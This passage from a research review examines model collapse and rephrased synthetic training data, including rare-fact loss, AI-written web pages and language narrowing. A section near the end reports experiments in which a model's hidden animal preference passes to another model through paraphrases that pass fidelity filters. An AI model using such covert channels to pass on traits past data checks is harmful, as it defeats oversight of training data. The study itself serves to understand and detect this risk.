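Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that accumulation avoids collapse, but their own error bound would count as collapse under a stricter definition. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under three of them, collapse means that loss on real data increases at all, increases catastrophically, or grows without limit. Under four others, it means that the generated text loses its variance, merges or drops whole categories, loses rare content, or contains things that the real data never did. Under the eighth, it means that the scaling law changes so that extra data helps less than it should.

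Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one study, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The study called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as support for their view because the error had stopped rising. By the strictest definition, even WRAP showed collapse, since its rewrites made the models slightly worse at predicting C4.

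Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the 2023 preprint of the *Nature* paper switches between definitions of collapse. The preprint defines collapse as lost tails and blurred categories, but its Gaussian theorem proves that the distance from the original distribution grows without limit. This growth comes from drift in the mean, while the shrinking variance contributes only a bounded amount. With 100 samples a round, the mean drifts by about 0.8 standard deviations in 70 rounds. In the preprint's language experiment, perplexity levelled off, and the researchers instead cited text that the original model would never have produced as evidence of collapse.

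The position paper concludes that the most catastrophic forecasts rest on unrealistic conditions, especially the assumption that developers throw away all earlier data. That criticism applies to much of the literature, including the *Nature* experiment's runs without any original text. However, Schaeffer is also an author of the accumulation study, so the paper partly defends its authors' earlier work. They still regard the loss of rare content as a real threat.

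### Checking the text or changing the loss

Developers usually filter a model's output before training on it, which brings in outside information. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied how such a filter, or verifier, affects training over many rounds. In their linear regression, the verifier has its own estimate of the true weights and accepts an example if the answer is close enough to what that estimate predicts.

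At first, filtering can make the model better than it was after training on real data alone, because it discards the worst random errors and generating many examples averages out the rest. In the long run, the model converges to the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges but not the estimate it converges to. The early gains therefore level off or turn into losses unless the verifier is perfectly accurate.

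The researchers saw similar behaviour when they fine-tuned a 135-million-parameter language model to write summaries. In a test on images, a model first trained on only 500 handwritten digits collapsed without the filter, but with it the model improved over 40 rounds of training, until its digits looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000.

Rephrasing pipelines also use verifiers, namely quality classifiers and faithfulness checks. In a single round, a classifier affects only which rewrites are kept. If developers applied the same classifier to generation after generation, the theory suggests that the corpus would drift towards text the classifier scores highly. The *RePro* developers saw a faster version of this drift when they rewarded their generator with a classifier's score and it produced vague academic prose.

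A model can also filter its own output, as Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*. They prove that without enough real data, error grows exponentially over the rounds. Filtering of this kind adds no outside information. In a single run, Sumit and colleagues kept only the answers their model was most confident about, and the model became more overconfident.

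*ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) changes the training loss instead. The researchers noticed that a model gives higher probabilities to text it wrote itself than to new text. Their truncated cross-entropy ignores every token that the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9, so the model learns only from less predictable tokens, which are more likely to carry rare content. *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published a study of the method, as Parker (2026) reports in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*.

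The researchers tested this on small Llama and Gemma models in six stages. At each stage, the newest model regenerated the whole previous training set, and the researchers added the same amount of new human text. The share of human text fell from 100% in the first stage to about a sixth in the last. To measure knowledge retention, they checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to a true continuation of a passage than to a false one. With the new loss, models could be trained on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing.

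Truncated cross-entropy delays collapse without preventing it. In the five-round test by Sumit and colleagues, it kept the model from becoming overconfident but didn't make the model noticeably better at giving its correct answers more confidence than its wrong ones.

### What a source document changes

Rephrasing differs from these loops in three ways, and each removes a cause of collapse.

In rephrasing, the generator works from a source document. A model writing freely about footbridges would almost never mention the one at Tolley Mill, so a corpus of its output would lose the bridge. Even a small generator mentions the bridge when asked to rewrite the notice, because the notice names it. Whether a rare fact survives then depends on how faithfully the generator rewrites the source, rather than on chance in sampling. In the *Nature* experiment, each block of text also began from real articles,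 but the model had to invent what came next.

Developers also usually rewrite only once, so n = 1 in the formula from *A Tale of Tails*. They mostly keep the original page in the training set with its rewrite, which is the simplest form of accumulation. A fact missing from the rewrite is still on the original page, though it appears less often in training than it would in a corpus of raw text alone.

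This doesn't answer *Strong Model Collapse*, which is about mixtures of real and synthetic data. Yet in Meta's thousand-model study, a mixture with one third rewrites beat raw text at every length tested. The most likely reason for the conflict is that the model in the theory applies the same weights to real and synthetic examples, so it must compromise between them. A language model predicts from the preceding text, so it can often distinguish a chatty web page from a polished rewrite after the first sentence and learn to predict each differently. The rewrites may also contain knowledge from the generator that the raw pages lack, which the theory doesn't allow for. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the gains could still hide a small permanent error.

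Template collapse, the uniform structure that FinePhrase found in some generators' output, can appear in the first round, without repeated training on model output.

### Rewrites of rewrites

The protection weakens if a generator rewrites text that another model has already rewritten. If every round kept 95% of the key points, as *RePro*'s single round did, 77% would remain after five rounds and 60% after ten. This assumes each round loses points at random. In practice, losses might slow, because the points that survive the first rewrite are probably the prominent ones. Invented details would also accumulate, and a later generator couldn't distinguish them from the original facts.

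*ForTIFAI*'s regeneration loop resembles this, because its oldest text passes through one model after another. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues couldn't reliably observe collapse in fewer than six stages. That is mildly reassuring about one or two rounds of rewriting, but their models also received new human text at every stage and trained on small datasets for ten epochs at a time. None of WRAP, Meta's study, FinePhrase, REWIRE and *RePro* fed rewrites back to a generator, so they provide no evidence about repeated rewriting.

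A developer can avoid this kind of copying by always rewriting from the original crawl and recording each rewrite's source. The generator's own training data is harder to control. Several recent open models trained on trillions of tokens of model-written text, and developers will probably use some of them as the next generators. Their rewrites would still take facts from the source page, but their wording, emphasis and any added facts would come partly from earlier generators.

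### Raw pages that AI already wrote

Rewriting from the original crawl helps only if a person wrote the original page. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, examined a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, collected in July 2026. It found that 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship or substantial AI editing. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, over a third did.

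The full analysis covered 490,000 pages collected since 2021 and used Open Pangram, a model that detects AI-written text. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have written them, so around one percentage point of the 10% may be false positives. If the detector also misses AI text that people have edited, the true share would be higher.

The share also depends on the kind of site. This is the percentage of pages that the detector flagged:

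| Site ending | First half of 2021 | First half of 2024 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .com | 1.1 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| .org | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| .edu | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| .gov | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The figures for .edu and .gov in 2026 represent about sixteen and five flagged pages, respectively, so they are hard to distinguish from the detector's errors. University and government sites may be good sources of human text, although they cover only a small part of what people write about.

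*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled websites published between 2022 and 2025 from the Internet Archive. It found that 35% of newly published sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted, according to Mahasenan (2026) in *35 Percent of the Web is AI generated Now, Stanford-Imperial Study Finds*. The two studies used different archives and reached similar figures for recent text.

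By these numbers, if a developer rewrote a sample of the July 2026 crawl and trained on a "half raw, half rewritten" mixture, models would have written or heavily edited about 55% of the tokens, assuming that AI-written pages are of average length. If the sample included only pages published since ChatGPT's release, the figure would be about two-thirds. One in ten of the rewrites in the first case, and more than one in three in the second, would be based on text a model had already written or heavily edited.

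The web is still far from the closed loops in the collapse experiments. Its AI text comes from many models, and people often give those models new information, then check and edit the output. Pages crawled before 2023 also remain available. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* notes that no deployed AI system has collapsed. But old crawls contain nothing about events after 2022, so developers have to keep adding newer pages, where the share of AI text is highest.

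Quality filters may not remove that text. Classifiers trained to select clean, instructive prose could well score it highly, though Pew's study measured the crawl before any such filtering. Developers would have to run a detector before rewriting to learn how much of the corpus people originally wrote, because afterwards every page would look model-written.

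## Rare facts and varied language

A model trained on rephrased text can score higher on average and still miss things it would have learned from the raw pages. It is most likely to miss facts and expressions that appear in very few documents, and less common ways of writing. A single round of rewriting can cause both losses. In the closest test so far, four rewrites of every Wikipedia article together left out more than a quarter of the facts checked, but models trained on the rewrites answered factual questions about as well as models trained on the original articles.

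### A fact that stands in one document

Suppose the parking charge at Tolley Mill appears on only one web page, and each rewrite of that page has a 20% chance of omitting it. If a developer replaces the page with five rewrites instead of one, and the omissions are independent, the chance of losing the charge from the training set falls from 20% to 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if the generator omits parking details every time, five rewrites are no safer than one.

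| Text in the training set | Chance that the fact is missing | Average mentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rewrite | 20% | 0.8 |
| Five rewrites, independent omissions | 0.03% | 4 |
| Five rewrites that all omit the same details | 20% | 4 |
| The original and five rewrites | 0% | 5 |

The average number of mentions is the same whether or not the omissions coincide, so it can't reveal the problem.

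Keeping the original page in the training data guarantees that a fact appears at least once, but it can still appear less often than it would in training on raw text alone. In a run long enough to cover every page six times, the parking charge in the Tolley Mill notice would appear six times if the model trained on raw text, but only once if it trained on the original and five rewrites that all omitted the charge. Both sample rewrites of the notice left out the parking.

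### How much rewriting leaves out

In *AFCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent measured omissions across several rewrites of the same page. They rewrote English Wikipedia articles in WRAP's four styles and, separately, with Nemotron-CC's five prompts. They then sampled facts from the articles, such as a date or a row in a table, and used a 120-billion-parameter model to check whether the rewrites of an article stated each fact exactly. The four WRAP styles together covered 73.0% of the facts, and the five Nemotron-CC prompts together covered 77.0%.

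If each rewrite independently dropped half of the facts, only 6% would be missing from all four. For 27% to be missing from all four, each would have to drop 72%. *RePro*'s rewrites kept 95% of key points, which suggests that rewrites don't usually lose that much, although key points are coarser than single facts and the Tencent judge counted a full date reduced to a year as an omission. So the rewrites probably tended to drop the same facts.

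Shortening also played a part. The WRAP text came to 16.6 billion tokens, while *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training with synthetic text alone, puts the source articles from English Wikipedia at about 9 billion. The average rewrite was therefore about half as long as its source.

Wang and colleagues inspected 200 omitted facts by hand and found that rewrites tended to drop minor people and places, entries in lists and tables, and the day or month of a date. In their larger count, however, WRAP covered 72.9% of list and table facts, 73.4% of facts about minor entities and 72.5% of precise dates, nearly the same as its 73.0% overall. Coverage varied much more with the number of facts in an article. WRAP covered about 82% of the facts in articles with fewer than 100 and only 61.2% in articles with more. A breakdown for prose-only articles might have shown whether long tables explain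 the drop, but its figures for WRAP and Nemotron-CC are identical to those for all articles, which looks like an error.

### Recall depends on repetition

The best-known evidence on rare facts predates rephrasing. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and over 55% when about 10,000 did.

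To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers removed from C4 every document relevant to a sample of questions and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the model trained on all of C4 rarely answered those correctly either.

A model may not learn a fact that appears only once in its training data, but five rewrites that keep the fact could repeat it often enough for the model to learn it. Rewriting could therefore increase the number of facts a model can recall even while reducing the number in the corpus.

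The Tencent experiments fit that account. The researchers took a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and a 32-billion-parameter model, both already pre-trained, and trained each for 20 billion more tokens on one version of Wikipedia. PopQA has about 14,000 questions on subjects that range from famous to obscure, and SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 short factual questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

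| Further training text | PopQA, 7 billion | PopQA, 32 billion | SimpleQA Verified, 7 billion | SimpleQA Verified, 32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.1 | 29.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Raw articles | 25.2 | 32.0 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| WRAP rewrites | 25.7 | 32.5 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Nemotron-CC rewrites | 26.4 | 33.0 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| AFCS text | 29.8 | 37.2 | 6.2 | 9.1 |

Models trained on ordinary rewrites did slightly better on PopQA than models trained on the raw articles, and no better on SimpleQA Verified, where a gap of 0.7 points could be due to chance. The rewrites left out a quarter of the facts, which apparently lowered scores about as much as the rewording raised them.

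AFCS, the researchers' own method, extracts individual facts from each article and then has the generator write text that must state them. It covered 85.1% of the sampled facts, but those facts have the same format as the ones AFCS extracts, which may inflate the figure. At the smaller size, AFCS also improved PopQA results over the raw articles by more than twice as much as the other methods did.

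Another experiment shows more directly that leaving out facts reduces recall. Using only question-and-answer text, the researchers discarded half of the extracted facts and wrote more questions about the rest to keep the training length the same. The gain on PopQA fell from 4.0 points to 1.8, so the extra questions didn't make up for the missing facts.

Obscure subjects gained the most from rewriting. On subjects with fewer than 100 Wikipedia page views a month, WRAP rewrites raised the smaller model's accuracy from 25.1% to 32.5%, while on subjects with more than 10,000 they lowered it from 50.6% to 48.7%. Rewriting therefore doesn't seem to have damaged knowledge of rare facts. But the researchers don't split the raw-article results by popularity, so raw text may have helped obscure subjects even more. Page views are also a poor measure of how many training documents cover a subject.

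Of the published experiments on recall described here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of rephrasing, because it kept the starting model, articles and training length the same. It can't show what happens when rewrites replace pages from the start of pre-training. The models had already been trained on a lot of web text, which probably contained many of the facts. The generator had probably learned much of Wikipedia too.

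### Models trained mostly on synthetic text

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* describes a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft pre-trained on synthetic text alone, with more than 20 passes over each source. Microsoft compared it with phi-3-medium, which had trained on web and synthetic text. The synthetic-only model matched or beat phi-3-medium on seven of eight tests but scored 14.8 points lower on the trivia test TriviaQA. The deficit shrank to 7.7 points when rewritten web pages made up half of the training text. The rewrites evidently contained facts that the other synthetic text lacked, but not enough to replace web text.

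Microsoft also compared mixtures for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens. One combined synthetic text with rewritten web pages, and another combined it with filtered raw pages. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the mixture with rewrites scored 3.7 points below the mixture Microsoft finally chose, while the one with raw pages scored 6.9 points above it. Yet the mixture with rewrites was 0.4 points ahead of the one with raw pages on the average of eight tests, so choosing between them by the average would have favored much worse factual recall. The gap in recall may partly reflect the choice of pages, since Microsoft had only 290 billion tokens of rewrites and 1.3 trillion of filtered web text.

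Phi-4's developers accepted a slightly lower average score to keep filtered web text in the final mixture, where it makes up 15% of the training tokens. They still list factual errors among the model's weaknesses. When asked who someone with a plausible name is, it sometimes invents a biography. They attribute this to the model's size, which is a reasonable explanation for a model with 14 billion parameters. Phi-4 scored 3.0 on SimpleQA, against 39.4 for GPT-4o, but this is weaker evidence about synthetic text than it seems, because Microsoft deliberately trained the model to decline questions it couldn't answer, which lowered the score.

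Results from newer fully synthetic recipes look better. *It's All Training* compares a 600-million-parameter model trained on a synthetic corpus with two otherwise identical models, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. Even after some fine-tuning to teach the other two the answer format, the synthetic model led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. These standard tests don't measure how well the model handles facts that few documents mention. The Wikipedia model scored 24.0% on MMLU, about the same as guessing, so at this size the test is a poor measure of what the model learned from its training text.

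### A narrower English

A rewrite can keep every fact and still lose the original wording. If a generator kept the parking charge in the Tolley Mill notice, it would probably change "2 quid" to "two pounds". The change would pass a faithfulness check, because these checks compare meanings.

Several studies have measured such changes when models revise human writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares the word frequencies of student essays before and after revision, using a measure that is zero when the frequencies are identical. People's own revisions typically scored 0.2 to 0.3. GPT-5 mini's revisions diverged nearly three times as much, and many scored above 0.7. Revising an essay gives a model more freedom than paraphrasing, so the model's scores are probably an upper bound for faithful rewrites.

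*Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) is closer to the practice of rephrasing. Rewrites by a Llama model were much more predictable than the originals, and their sentences varied less in length. Rewrites by LLaDA, a diffusion language model, also varied less in sentence length, but they used the most varied vocabulary and stayed closer to the source's wording. The narrowing therefore depends on the generator, which a developer can choose. The evidence on vocabulary is mixed. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that human-written papers tend to have more varied words and verbs than papers revised with a model, but not on every measure.

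Rephrasing can also remove traces of a writer's native language. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to guess a writer's native language from research abstracts in English. Their better classifier was right 72.8% of the time for papers published up to 2015 and 63.3% for papers from 2023 to 2025. Most of the decline came before 2023, so chatbots didn't start it. But when they had recent models rewrite the abstracts, accuracy fell by more than it had over the whole period. The other classifier's score for recognising British English fell from 0.565 to 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the misclassified abstracts were labelled American. There were 50 papers per language and period, so the figures for single languages are rough.

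*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) similarly finds that model rewrites keep the core meaning but make it harder to infer an author's personal traits. Classifiers still infer these traits at well above chance, but the rewrites shift their guesses towards certain kinds of author.

None of these studies trained a model on the rewrites. The evidence that less varied training text makes a model worse at handling varied language comes from the rephrasing experiments, in which models trained without raw pages did worse on old books, philosophy papers and the Lambada test. Kang and colleagues found a slightly narrower set of tokens in rewrites, but mixing rewrites with raw pages still helped.

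A model that rephrases web text may pass habits from its fine-tuning into the pre-training corpus. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by twelve models told to write plain prose. GPT-4.1 used 9.1 per 1,000 words and Meta's Llama models used none, while a sample of published human essays averaged 3.2. Freeburg thinks models learn the habit from web text full of Markdown, a formatting notation that uses dashes, and that fine-tuning then strengthens or removes it. The study didn't compare models trained with and without Markdown, so this explanation of the habit's origin is a conjecture.

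*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) reports that models without fine-tuning didn't restore headings to prose that had been stripped of them. Fine-tuning therefore looks like the main source of formatting habits such as adding headings. Nearly every rephrasing project uses a fine-tuned generator, so the rewrites can bring these habits into a corpus that would otherwise contain few of them. Freeburg adds that dataset descriptions don't record the formatting that extraction or rephrasing leaves behind.

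### Languages and dialects with little text

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that collapse would most hurt speakers of languages with little online text. Such languages and dialects are already in the tail of the training data, which a collapsing model loses first. Generated text can also more easily outnumber a small stock of real text. Collecting more real text is expensive, which pushes communities towards synthetic text, and automatic filters may mistake unusual but authentic language for noise.

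This position paper bases its central claim on other people's results. Some of its premises have been measured, including the loss of diversity in small collapse experiments and the tendency of models to invent more about minority groups. The claim that more data would bring smaller returns rests on theory. Jarvis and colleagues take a regression model in which a tenfold cut in error needs ten times as much real data, and calculate that it needs a hundred times as much if 10% of the data is synthetic. They accept that real systems may do better than the theory and small experiments suggest.

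In tests so far, rephrasing has helped more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. But all three languages have plenty of web text, and the tests measured general ability in the standard language. A generator that writes poor Yoruba, or turns Swiss German into standard German, could raise such scores while replacing the language the developer wanted to preserve. The results on British English make this plausible for dialects, but they come from published abstracts, not trained models.

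### What the generator adds

Generators also introduce errors. When Wang and colleagues checked 500 articles by hand, 94.1% of the extracted facts were correct and supported by the article. At that rate, about 18 million of the 312.7 million facts in the whole collection would be incorrect or unsupported. A second pass by the same model was meant to catch these errors, but leaving it out lowered PopQA accuracy only from 29.80% to 29.77%. Either the errors did little harm or PopQA didn't cover them.

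Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* warns that minor errors in a source passage can severely degrade the synthetic documents made from it, so the developers put a lot of effort into cleaning their sources. The report gives no figures for this effect.

Biases can also pass from the model that writes the data to the model trained on it. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on mixtures of real and model-written data across ten tasks and six types of bias. Performance suffered on tasks directly related to the bias. However, the synthetic examples could state the bias openly, which a faithful paraphrase shouldn't do.

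Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether a trait can pass from one model to another through paraphrases that preserve meaning. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words connected with the animal. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal.

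A model trained on paraphrases by a version that preferred dolphins named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases by a neutral version. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. The dolphin preference was passed on almost as strongly, at 18.1 points, when the paraphrased sentences insulted dolphins. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicates the effect with a preference for tigers in Llama 3.1 8B and traces it to a single direction in the model's internal activations.

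In both studies, the model that wrote the paraphrases and the model that learned from them started as copies of one another, so a subtle pattern in the wording could affect both in the same way. Pre-training instead starts from random weights and uses raw text as well as rewrites, which usually come from a different model. Gisler and colleagues call the evidence for transfer between different models mixed. Their result shows that checking rewrites for meaning can't rule out hidden traits, but it doesn't show that ordinary rephrasing passes them on. The risk is greater for a developer who fine-tunes a model on its own rewrites.

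### Tests that would notice

Standard benchmarks mostly test well-known facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that many TriviaQA questions concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant training documents. Even in PopQA, which includes obscure subjects, only about a tenth of the questions fall in the lowest band of page views, so a 10-point loss in that band would lower the overall score by about one point. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue more generally in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that current evaluation practices obscure how models behave on rare facts.

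Loss on held-out text is a poor measure of whether a model has learned rare facts, and more test data doesn't fix this. If a fact appears in only one document and that document is in the training set, no held-out text contains it. Facts that appear in two or three documents can turn up in the held-out text, but they barely affect the average loss. If one token in 10,000 depended on such a fact and its loss rose by 5, the average would rise by only 0.0005.

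A better test would plant facts that could not be in any generator's training data. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) provides most of the design. It includes a newly invented world of fictional creatures, with some facts in about 200 records and others in only one. The same base model generates the synthetic text and then trains on it, which rules out help from a stronger generator. The result is compared with the base model before this training and with one trained on the original records. The benchmark was built to test differentially private text, whose generation limits the influence of any single record, so it uses the single-record questions only to check privacy. Ordinary synthetic text passed on substantial knowledge of the repeated facts, but the private methods mostly failed to.

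To test rephrasing, researchers could insert invented facts into ordinary web pages, with each fact appearing in 1, 3, 10 or 100 documents. Some would be the main point of a page, and others a table row or a passing detail, such as where to park. After rewriting the pages, they would count which facts survived. They would then train models of the same size for the same length of time on raw pages repeated a well-tuned number of times, on rewrites alone, and on raw pages with one or several rewrites each. Testing the models on the facts would show how recall varied with a fact's frequency and its place on the page. Researchers could also test how many details invented by the generator each model repeats.

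The test needs many questions. If a model recalls about 10% of the facts in a band, the standard error is nearly one percentage point with 1,000 questions and 0.3 with 10,000. The bands with 3 and 10 documents would probably be the most informative, since models may learn almost nothing from a single mention, whichever text they train on.

Varied language needs to be measured separately from rare facts. Researchers could report loss separately for dialect writing, forum posts and old books, and count rare words and phrases in what each trained model writes. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on the corpus that takes little compute and can be run before training. It combines vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much several small models disagree about how predictable each document is. In the paper's small fine-tuning experiment, text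 that the check could flag didn't lower accuracy, so a warning would be a reason to test the trained model, not a measure of harm.
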